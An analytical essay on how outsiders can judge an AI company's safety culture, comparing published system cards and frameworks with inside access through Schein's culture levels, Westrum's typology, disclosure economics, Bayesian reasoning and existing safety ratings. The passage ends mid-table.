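# Judging an AI lab's safety culture: published documents compared with access to the inside

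## What safety culture is, and what outsiders can see of it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organization's members treat risk when safety competes with other aims. At a company that builds advanced AI models, the competing pressure usually comes from a release date, a large customer or a rival's progress. Regulators, investors, journalists and other outsiders can judge that culture either by reading what the company publishes or, if the company lets them in, by looking at records, talking to staff and watching people work.

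Suppose two companies publish equally good safety documents, with the same tests and the same promise to delay a release if a model is dangerous. In the first company, engineers know about the promise and have seen it delay a launch. In the second, a small policy team wrote the document, and nobody who ships models has opened it since. An outsider with only the documents cannot tell the companies apart. Whether visiting the companies would help depends on what safety culture is and where it shows.

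### A term from Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. For some years its meaning stayed open, and there was little guidance on how to assess it. INSAG tried to fix this in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

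The word "overriding" makes the definition demanding, because the group wanted safety to come before production and project schedules whenever they conflict. The definition also covers both the framework that managers build and the way staff respond to it. The British rail safety body RSSB lists several other definitions in *What is safety culture?*, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic", and finds no universal one.

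INSAG's members recognized that safety culture would be hard to check. A questioning attitude is intangible, and they expected every organization that read their description to reply, "But this is what we do already". Good procedures would not be enough evidence, since people can follow them mechanically. INSAG's members therefore assumed that intangible qualities leave tangible traces, and wrote questions about the traces. The appendix to INSAG-4 has more than a hundred questions about the plant's operator alone. They include whether the company has issued a safety policy statement, whether staff can give examples of what it means, whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on a candidate's attitude to safety, and what a maintenance worker would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake.

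The group meant the questions for self-examination, in which an organization can inspect anything it wants. An outsider can answer the first question from a published document, but very few of the others.

### What AI companies publish

A system card is a document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a more general policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Frameworks mostly describe measures that developers "intend to implement", in the wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They have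 since become more comprehensive, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the companies, finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides. They also contain little about risk culture, an item on which eight of twelve companies scored 10% or lower in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

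Risk reports are a newer kind of document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first issued under the company's current framework, assesses its activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic planned to issue a new one every three to six months. These reports describe the organization more directly than a system card does, but the public does not see all of the text. Anthropic redacted passages from the public version of its risk report on the Mythos Preview model. It showed them to its technical staff and promised to show them to some outside reviewers, whom it would ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

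### Three layers of culture

The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein offered an account of why such documents are hard to read for culture. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, separates three levels by how visible they are:

- Artefacts are whatever a newcomer can see and hear, including offices, rituals, organization charts, everyday behaviour and published lists of values.
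- Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they believe and how they say they ought to act.
- Underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that members find it inconceivable to act on any others.

Assumptions form when a leader's proposal keeps working until the group forgets that it was ever a proposal. If an AI company's last ten safety reviews all ended in a launch, its staff might come to assume, without anyone deciding it, that a safety review is just the step before a launch.

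Schein describes artefacts as "easy to observe and very difficult to decipher". The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but an observer could not tell from the stones alone that the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Maya ones were also temples.

The system card that Anthropic (2026) published for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, includes a log of corrections. On June 25, 2026, the company changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the text. It also admitted that the card had described a change in the grading of one test that was not yet in place for the published scores. The card is an artefact, and its prose conveys espoused values. The log is a rather good artefact because it shows the company publicly recording small errors. But it would look the same whether staff routinely checked published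 claims against the experiments or a stranger had written in to complain. A system card therefore gives outsiders evidence of Schein's first two levels, but they can only guess at the third.

Schein recommends living in the group long enough to understand its culture, or talking to insiders if time is short. The practical advice quoted in *Nuclear Safety Culture* is to look for conflicts between what people do and what the organization states in its policies and vision statements, then ask what drives the behaviour. A reader of published documents sees only what the organization states.

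The scheme also helps to separate safety culture from safety climate, which is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Schein treats climate as a product of the underlying assumptions, and so as another artefact. Climate can presumably change faster than those assumptions. A frightening incident or a good speech from the chief executive could change the answers within a week without changing the habits that determine the next launch decision.

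### Work on paper and work in practice

Schein distinguishes between the values people espouse and their "theories-in-use", the assumptions that guide what they do, a distinction he borrows from the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Hewlett-Packard espoused consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. The same gap exists between the work that procedures describe and the work that people do. Organizational researchers call such a gap decoupling when it lasts.

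A lab's published account of its safeguards can differ from what happens inside without anyone lying. Anthropic's February risk report listed "real-time classifier guards", filters that screen conversations as they happen, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and rated the risk from non-novel weapons of that kind "very low but not negligible". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and retroactively raised its rating of that risk. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

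The February report described the protection as it was designed to work, so even a careful reader would not have found the hole. Interviews would probably have missed it too, because staff had not noticed it. Inside access helps an outsider only if it includes the relevant evidence, which in this case would have been in the system's logs and settings, if someone had thought to compare them with the policy.

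### How an organization treats bad news

The sociologist Ron Westrum proposed classifying cultures by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information, which can be judged without knowing what people privately think. In the version of his table that Geraghty reproduces in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, a pathological organization is driven by power, punishes people who bring bad news and responds to failure by finding a scapegoat. A bureaucratic organization is driven by rules, neglects people who bring bad news and responds to failure with "justice". A generative organization is driven by performance, trains people to bring bad news and responds to failure with an inquiry. The aviation paper *The case for change* describes the three types as hiding, restraining and valuing information, respectively.

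A tester at an AI company might find, two days before a launch, that the new model gives dangerous chemistry advice in a language the official tests did not cover. In a pathological company, her manager would ask who authorized the extra testing. In a bureaucratic one, she would file a report, which would wait for a meeting the following week, after the launch. In a generative one, she would reach someone who could stop the launch that afternoon, and a colleague would start checking other languages. The first two companies could publish the same system card, and in the bureaucratic one its writers might not know what it leaves out.

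*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites a related five-stage scale and advises auditors to ask whether a company looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident. This makes disclosures of failure hard to score. The classifier gap counts against Anthropic's ability to notice faults, but its disclosure counts in favour of the company's willingness to publish them. A company that has disclosed nothing similar may have better filters, or it may never have looked for faults in them.

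### The rungs of access

There are several degrees of access between reading a lab's website and working in its building. The table pairs each with a question, adapted from INSAG-4, that an outsider with that access has a fair chance of answering.

| Rung | What the outsider gets | A question it can help answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | System cards, safety frameworks, risk reports | Does the stated policy put safety first? |
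| Answers to questionnaires | Written replies from the company or its staff | Does a senior manager have safety as a main duty? |
| Confidential records | Board minutes, approval emails, incident reports | How quickly did managers act on the last safety review? |
| Interviews | Conversations with staff and executives | Can staff explain the policy with an example? |
| A short visit | A few meetings, a walk through the work | Do supervisors ask about problems or only about schedules? |
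| Residence | Weeks or years among the staff | Do people follow procedures when a quicker way exists? |

This order is rough, since a resident without access to the files can know less about a particular decision than a stranger who has read the emails. Records can also correct the published account. Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reports the model's assessment that one section was "more reassuring than the full record". The model is hardly an independent reviewer of its maker's account, but no outside reader could have made the comparison.

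Brundage and colleagues estimate the time and cost of increasingly deep audits. An audit of a few weeks, which they loosely estimate at $300,000 to $600,000, relies on the company's own statements for most things and cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. With months, decision records and interviews across several departments, auditors can find such gaps in the areas they examine, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. Only the next level, a multiyear engagement with authority to look at anything, includes a proper assessment of safety culture, and in January 2026 they considered it not yet feasible. They knew of no established precedents for assessing an AI company's risk culture. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described audits of organizational safety as uncommon in AI. Some outsiders do see more than published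 documents. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report and already knew of changes that had yet to reach the public version, and a few evaluators have since worked inside AI companies.

### Culture and outcomes

Even with the fullest access, an outsider sees culture, which is only one of the things that determine whether anyone gets hurt. A company can be careless for years without an accident, or careful and still meet a hazard that nobody understood. Chernobyl turned out to be a less clear-cut case than it first seemed. The early IAEA account, quoted by Brundage and colleagues, blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules". Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's retrospective, relays a later view that the operators did put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state, but that nobody had spelled out some of the vital rules they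 had supposedly broken, or told them how hazardous the reactor was at low power. A more conscientious shift would have lacked the same information. INSAG would reply that the failure to inform the operators was itself a failure of safety culture higher up, since its concept extends to designers and researchers. That is fair, but it means that an inspector who watched only the control room could have missed the danger even if the crew's work was admirable.

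INSAG-4 claims only that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term". In the meantime, inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses and significant events. AI companies replace their models within months, have fewer agreed measures, and worry most about catastrophes that have not happened, so their accident record is weak evidence about their culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters, warns against treating culture as a part one can install for a predictable reduction in risk. On this view, culture affects which safety actions are "available, intelligible, and legitimate", but people still have to take them. A favourable verdict on an AI company's culture is therefore a prediction about what its staff will do when a test result is bad, and does not establish whether the test would have caught the danger.

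## What a disclosure or a visit can prove in theory

Economists have an optimistic answer to the puzzle of the two companies with equally good documents. If companies can prove what they claim, a reader can identify the worse one from what it leaves out, without inside access.

### Why silence should count against a company

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, so he gains nothing by withholding the exact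 number.

Suppose five AI labs each know what share of last year's launches waited for the safety review to finish, and the true figures are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. If all five keep quiet, a reader can only assume the average, 60%, for each, so the two labs above that average gain by publishing. The three silent labs now average 40%, so the lab at 60% publishes as well. The last two average 30%, so the lab at 40% publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, lets readers work out the last lab's figure even if it stays silent.

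Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport it. The salesman will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would, so the buyer's estimate is never lower than the data justify. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, and estimates that are never too low can be right on average only if they are right every time. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom described as "extreme skepticism".

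Neither proof needs competition. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, and he still ends up telling the truth.

### Where the argument fails for AI labs

Grossman limited his argument to claims that a third party can check at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, because "best" is undefined. A lab's statement that safety is its highest priority has the same defect. More precise statements do not help much if outsiders cannot see the evidence. A system card might say that testers had two weeks with the final model, which an employee could confirm in minutes but a reader cannot. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warns that when the links between measurements, safety claims and safeguards break, readers get "only partial traceability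 to the decision record".

A lab's published claim to have a strong safety culture is only partially verifiable in the sense used in *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), meaning that some senders have no message that would distinguish them from all other senders regardless of what the audience believes. A lab with a strong culture has no such message, because a lab with a weak one can publish the same statement. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning to AI products, suggests that firms then have an incentive to display cues of trustworthiness instead of verifiable evidence.

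Grossman argued that a seller can offer a warranty when quality is hard to describe. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and that promise costs more for a maker of bad cars. An AI company could make a similar promise for ordinary faults, but no company could pay the claims for the catastrophes that safety frameworks address.

Disclosure also has to be free. Details of a dangerous-capability test might help someone misuse the model, reveal a method to competitors or be used in a lawsuit. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) reduces several older models of this problem to one rule. A company of quality x, with a disclosure cost of c, discloses only if x − c is at least P, the quality that the audience attributes to a silent company. P must equal the average quality of the companies that stay silent. Suppose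 that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that disclosure costs every company 10 points. Every company below P + 10 then stays silent. Their average quality is half of P + 10, which equals P only if P is 10. So every company below 20 stays silent, and the audience cannot tell a company of quality 19 from one of quality 1.

In the general version of the model, the cost of disclosure varies, and only the company knows it. A silent company might then be a bad one or a good one with a lot to protect. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated the model on managers' earnings forecasts and found that costs were high on average and varied widely. They also show that unravelling can happen despite these costs. If disastrous results are common enough, the audience will think so badly of silence that even companies with poor results prefer to disclose. Readers do not seem nearly that suspicious of a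 quiet AI lab.

AI labs most clearly fail the condition that the audience must know what is missing. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but the reader of a system card does not know how many tests the company ran. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme in the literature, that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that she has no more. A formula from Jung and Kwon (1988), which Bertomeu and colleagues reproduce, gives a sense of the problem's size. Suppose that scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure is free. If one lab in ten never ran the test, every lab that scored below about 24 can keep quiet and pass for one that has no result. If half the labs never ran it, the cut-off rises to about 41.

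Some labs really will have nothing to report. Anthropic could not have disclosed the gap in its classifiers before anyone there noticed it. A rule that forces companies to publish every result would not reveal problems they have not noticed, and it might give them a reason to run fewer tests.

The audience complicates disclosure in two more ways. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses senders who do not know what their audience wants. A lab that announced a three-month delay for a safety review would please a regulator but might alarm an investor, so even a careful lab could prefer to say nothing. Silence can also reassure people when they expect bad news to come out. *No news is good news*, a model of disclosure under the threat of litigation, finds that the market then rewards a firm for having nothing to announce. If the law made AI companies report serious incidents,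 a year without reports would look safe, even at a company that had no way to detect incidents.

Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely learn what a company left out, so they get little such feedback.

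Long disclosures are harder to judge. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman presents the most favourable items. The buyer copes by assuming that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Most people will read only a summary of it, and few will assume that the rest is no better than the worst item in the summary.

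A lab's silence is some evidence of bad news when it concerns a narrow item that everyone expects and someone can check. If every rival reports a result on the same public test, a missing result is a bad sign. More items like that would be useful, such as the number of launches that a safety review delayed. For culture as a whole, though, readers have no agreed list of what a complete disclosure would contain.

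### Signals that cost something

A company that cannot prove its intentions can still signal them by doing something that a less careful company would find too costly. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board. They define costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if it fails to keep its word. Their four types follow the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what happens later.

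| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | Example from CSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, such as accounting for chips in data centres |
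| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can offset them over time | Investment in more interpretable models |

In a CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compare how OpenAI and Anthropic signalled their commitment to safety. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers received it well, but it did less to convince people of the company's commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. That launch led competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, and gave up potential revenue by doing so. They class this delay as an instalment cost and treat it as the more credible signal.

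The comparison is reasonable, but it is hard to tell from outside why a company has delayed a release. A company holding back a finished chatbot looks the same as one whose chatbot is not ready, until someone explains the difference. If the explanation comes from the company, the reader still has to trust its word.

Low-cost versions of these signals may achieve very little. In Quek's experiments on international relations, three of the four types of signal were more credible than free ones only when their cost was high. The fourth type, signals with reducible costs, gained credibility even when the cost was low.

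Even a promise that required a real sacrifice can later become unreliable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the people who made the promise may be replaced or come to want different things, and that the gains from breaking it may grow until they exceed any penalty. Both problems seem at least as serious for a fast-growing company as for a government.

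In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth around $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. In February 2026, a new version of the policy replaced that commitment with goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, accused the company of dropping a "veneer of safety". That seems too harsh as a verdict on the culture, since changing a policy in public is better than quietly ignoring it. But Anthropic could evidently bear the penalty for withdrawing the promise, so the promise was weaker evidence than it looked in 2023.

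Two months later the company decided that Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks made a broad release irresponsible, and gave the model only to selected partners. Giving up those sales is better evidence of its safety culture than a promise to do so, but a careless company that feared liability might have made the same decision.

### When practice drifts away from policy

Outsiders can learn about leaders' decisions from a costly signal, but the daily work may differ. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because the outside world expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Departments, plans and procedures make an organization look legitimate, while its members work in whatever way is practical. Such an organization has reason to keep inspections ceremonial, because inspectors can uncover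 "events and deviations" that damage its legitimacy, according to a passage from the paper reproduced on the web page *Policy Evaluation*. On this theory, an AI company might write a safety framework mainly because customers and legislators expect one, without anyone intending to deceive them.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A lab has the first gap if its policy requires a test before each launch and the staff skip it. It has the second if the staff always run the test as required but the test does not measure the danger. Bromley and Powell consider the second gap more common and more consequential. They associate it with activities whose effects are hard to trace, and expect it to produce complicated internal structures, constant reform and a diversion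 of resources from the organization's main goals.

An observer inside the lab has a good chance of noticing that staff skip a safety test, but she could spend a year there without noticing that the test is useless, because everyone would be following the policy conscientiously. To catch that, she would need technical knowledge and an independent measure of the danger, and such measures are scarce for the worst risks from AI. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility has to move on from whether companies carry out their programmes to what the programmes achieve.

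A gap between policy and practice does not prove bad faith either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. At an AI company, one team might skip a safety review to meet a deadline and another because it didn't know the review applied, and both teams' records would lack the same form.

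Michael Power, a professor of accounting, extended this kind of criticism to the inspectors. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he argued that auditors often examine an organization's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control. The organization responds by making itself easy to audit. It may set up a compliance office that deals with the auditors and leaves everyone else undisturbed, or it may reshape its work around whatever the auditors can check. In both cases the audit reassures people, but it is hard to say how much the auditors have learned. An auditor at an AI lab might confirm that a named person had signed a risk assessment before every launch. Staff would soon learn that the signature mattered, and the auditor would keep finding signatures whether or not anyone had thought about the risk.

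Power offered a diagnosis, and it would take field evidence to show how often auditors go wrong in this way. But his argument implies that an outsider learns very little from knowing a lab was audited until she knows what would have made it fail.

### How far the evidence should move an outsider

All of these arguments affect how much more often a given piece of evidence turns up at labs with a strong safety culture than at labs with a weak one. That number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule shows what to do with it:

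odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence at a strong lab ÷ probability of the evidence at a weak lab)

Milgrom used the odds form of Bayes' rule to define good news as evidence that becomes more likely as quality rises. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

An outsider who thinks a lab's culture is equally likely to be strong or weak starts with odds of 1. Suppose 90% of strong labs and 75% of weak labs publish a good safety document (all numbers in this example are invented). Such a document has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2, and raises the outsider's belief that the culture is strong from 50% to 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%. Suppose also that an observer who spends time inside finds no serious problem at 70% of strong labs and 20% of weak ones. The table applies the rule to several things the outsider might learn.

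| What the outsider learns | Strong labs | Weak labs | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the culture is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab published a good document | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| The lab did not publish one | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| An observer free to publish found no serious problem | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| The report is clean, but labs silently suppress half of all adverse findings | 85% | 60% | 1.4 | 59% |
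| The report is clean, and the observer could have said that something was withheld but did not | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| The observer says that the lab withheld something | 15% | 40% | 0.4 | 27% |

A missing document moves belief much further than a good one does, which is what remains of the unravelling argument once most companies publish.

The fourth row shows what happens if the lab has a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from the observer's report before publication, and uses it without leaving a trace. Out of 100 strong labs, 70 have clean reports and 30 have adverse ones. The labs remove half of the adverse findings, so 85 reports look clean. Out of 100 weak labs, 20 have clean reports and 80 have adverse ones, so 60 look clean. The observer saw as much as before, but her visit loses most of its value because weak labs have more to suppress. Even if labs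 removed only one adverse finding in ten, a clean report would raise belief that a lab is strong to 72% instead of 78%. If they removed all of them, every report would be clean and would carry no information.

Under the remedy in the last two rows, the observer only has to reveal that the lab removed something, not what it removed. A clean report without such a notice then supports the same conclusion as it would if the lab had no right to redact. In the example, labs remove only adverse findings, so a notice damages the lab as much as a published adverse finding would. Real companies also have trade secrets and dangerous technical details to protect. If both strong and weak labs also removed such material from 30% of the reports with no adverse finding, a notice would lower belief only to about 44%, and a clean report without a notice would still raise it to 78%.

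The ratio of 3.5 is the weakest part of the calculation. It holds only if the observer can recognize a serious problem and the lab does not behave differently while she is there. Power's ritual auditor might pass 90% of strong labs and 80% of weak ones. His approval would raise belief to only 53%, slightly less than the published document does alone, and the audit costs far more.

An outsider can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for a document and a visit gives 4.2 and a belief of 81%, but this is valid only if the two are independent given the lab's culture. On the same assumption, five good documents would take belief to 71%, but if one policy team wrote all five, the last four add very little.

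### What an offer of access signals

A lab's offer to let an observer in is evidence about its safety culture, even before she visits. In the example, she would find a serious problem at 80% of weak labs and 30% of strong ones, so weak labs risk more by inviting her. Suppose that at first 60% of strong labs and 20% of weak labs offer access. An offer is then three times as likely from a strong lab as from a weak one (a likelihood ratio of 3), which raises the probability that the lab is strong from 50% to 75% before the visit begins.

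Once several rivals have offered access, a lab that refuses begins to look as if it is hiding something, so weak labs start to offer it too. If 95% of strong labs and 90% of weak ones offer access, an offer raises the probability that a lab is strong from 50% to only about 51%, while a refusal lowers it to 33%. If the law required access everywhere, an offer would provide no evidence about a lab's strength. In both cases, the observer's findings would be as strong evidence as before, provided that she could still see and publish as much.

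But a weak lab that feels obliged to offer access will try to limit what the observer can see or report, for example through a short visit, staff chosen by management or a broad right to redact. These limits make it easier for a weak lab to match a strong lab's offer, and they make the resulting report less informative. When every company offers access, an outsider should pay more attention to the terms: who chooses the meetings and records, who can end the visit, and what the observer may publish. A strong lab may have good reasons to keep some material secret, but it would have much less reason to stop the observer from saying that material is missing.

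## Grading AI companies from what they publish

Few outsiders will be offered access, so most have to rely on published documents. Several organizations have used these documents to score AI companies, and three of the ratings cover most of the leading ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores only the companies' safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a research team centred at Stanford, scores openness.

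### How the three ratings work

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from system cards, policies, research papers, executives' interviews, news reports and benchmark results. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards, but each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The Institute averaged these grades into domain scores, and the domain scores into an overall score.

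Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C fits the rule applied to Anthropic, whose score fell just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

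The index also draws on a questionnaire. In April the Institute emailed the companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies and the rest about topics such as external testing, safety teams and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Replying counts in a company's favour, because participation is one of the indicators, but nobody checks the replies. The Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official statements are truthful, that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue" safety culture.

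Stelling and colleagues used narrower evidence, scoring twelve safety frameworks and ignoring the companies' other publications, partly so that firms with large publication departments would not gain an advantage. Their 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% if a company's framework does not mention the subject to 100% if it covers the subject in exemplary depth. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that copied the industry's best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which was in place before the company withdrew its promise to pause.

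The *Transparency Index* uses simpler scoring, giving a company one point or none for each indicator, up to a maximum of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The team describes this as a deterioration, but the average can also change when the companies or questions differ between editions.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, shows how strict the scorers are. OpenAI earned only one point on the first 29 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and other resources. It earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI scored zero on an indicator relevant to safety culture because it did not disclose how it divides computing power among the teams that build a model and prepare it for release. That breakdown might have shown how much computing power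 the safety staff get.

The Stanford scorers reward candour even when a company discloses something unfavourable. For example, a company can earn the point on the pay and protection of data workers by admitting that it does not know how its contractors treat them. A company with a high score is therefore open about its practices, but those practices may still be bad.

### What a risk-culture score measures

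Only one of SaferAI's 65 criteria is directly about whether a company has "a strong risk culture". To earn credit, a framework must include a commitment to build such a culture or some of its components, such as risk training and safety drills. NVIDIA, better known for chips than for frontier models, scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies. The main evidence is a passage in which the company describes making "risk-aware practices" part of what its engineers, researchers and product managers do every day, with training and open dialogue to help. NVIDIA also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams, which it says reveal early warning signs. In the detailed scoring, Stelling and colleagues justify the score in one sentence, citing NVIDIA's explicit mention of embedding these practices in daily work.

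Anthropic and xAI scored 50% each, Anthropic for mandatory training in information security and xAI for an employee survey. But xAI lists the survey among things it "may publish", and the questions would be about future AI capabilities and benchmark results. Even if xAI ran the survey, it wouldn't show whether engineers feel able to delay a launch. Meta, Amazon, G42 and Naver scored zero.

NVIDIA's 75% measures how fully its framework describes a risk culture, so in Schein's terms it is a score for espoused values. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method records whether a commitment is present but cannot detect whether the process behind it is good. They may therefore overrate a company that makes detailed promises and follows through poorly, or underrate one that does more than it writes down.

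There is reason to think both errors happen. Any company could easily copy NVIDIA's paragraph, so such a paragraph probably provides almost no evidence about a company's safety culture. The study also suggests that companies outside the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they promise, which would make ambitious promises easier to publish. A careful company, meanwhile, might leave such a paragraph out on legal advice, because detailed commitments can create liability. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to promote a healthy risk culture, so more paragraphs of this kind will presumably appear.

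Stanford CRFM would probably have given NVIDIA's sentence zero. It gave zero to OpenAI's statement that its data pipeline "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", because the statement had no substantive information about the processing. Beside each indicator, Stanford CRFM prints an answer that would have earned the point, which in this case lists six named processing steps in order. A comparable answer on risk culture might give the date of the last safety drill, how many people took part and what the company changed afterwards. The Stanford standard seems better for judging culture, because an inspector or a former employee could show that a date or a number is false, while it is hard to imagine what would show that a company had failed to embed risk-aware practices.

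The score also hardly affects the overall rating. Risk culture is one of three equally weighted criteria in a culture category, which makes up a tenth of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total:

1/3 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/120

NVIDIA's 75% score on risk culture adds about 0.6 of a percentage point to its overall score of 16%. A company that went from not mentioning risk culture to a perfect score on it would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point.

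The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring conduct with its "reporting culture" indicator, for which experts consider leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence. They found several companies whose treatment of dissenting employees did not match their written policies. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, they had almost no evidence. Some experts concluded there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. Both remarks are fair, but readers can learn little from them about how those companies treat bad news.

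### Whether separate ratings agree

The Institute and SaferAI both rated five of the same companies. The table sets their results side by side.

| Company | Safety index, overall | Safety index, frameworks domain | Framework study, overall | Framework study, risk culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% | 50% |
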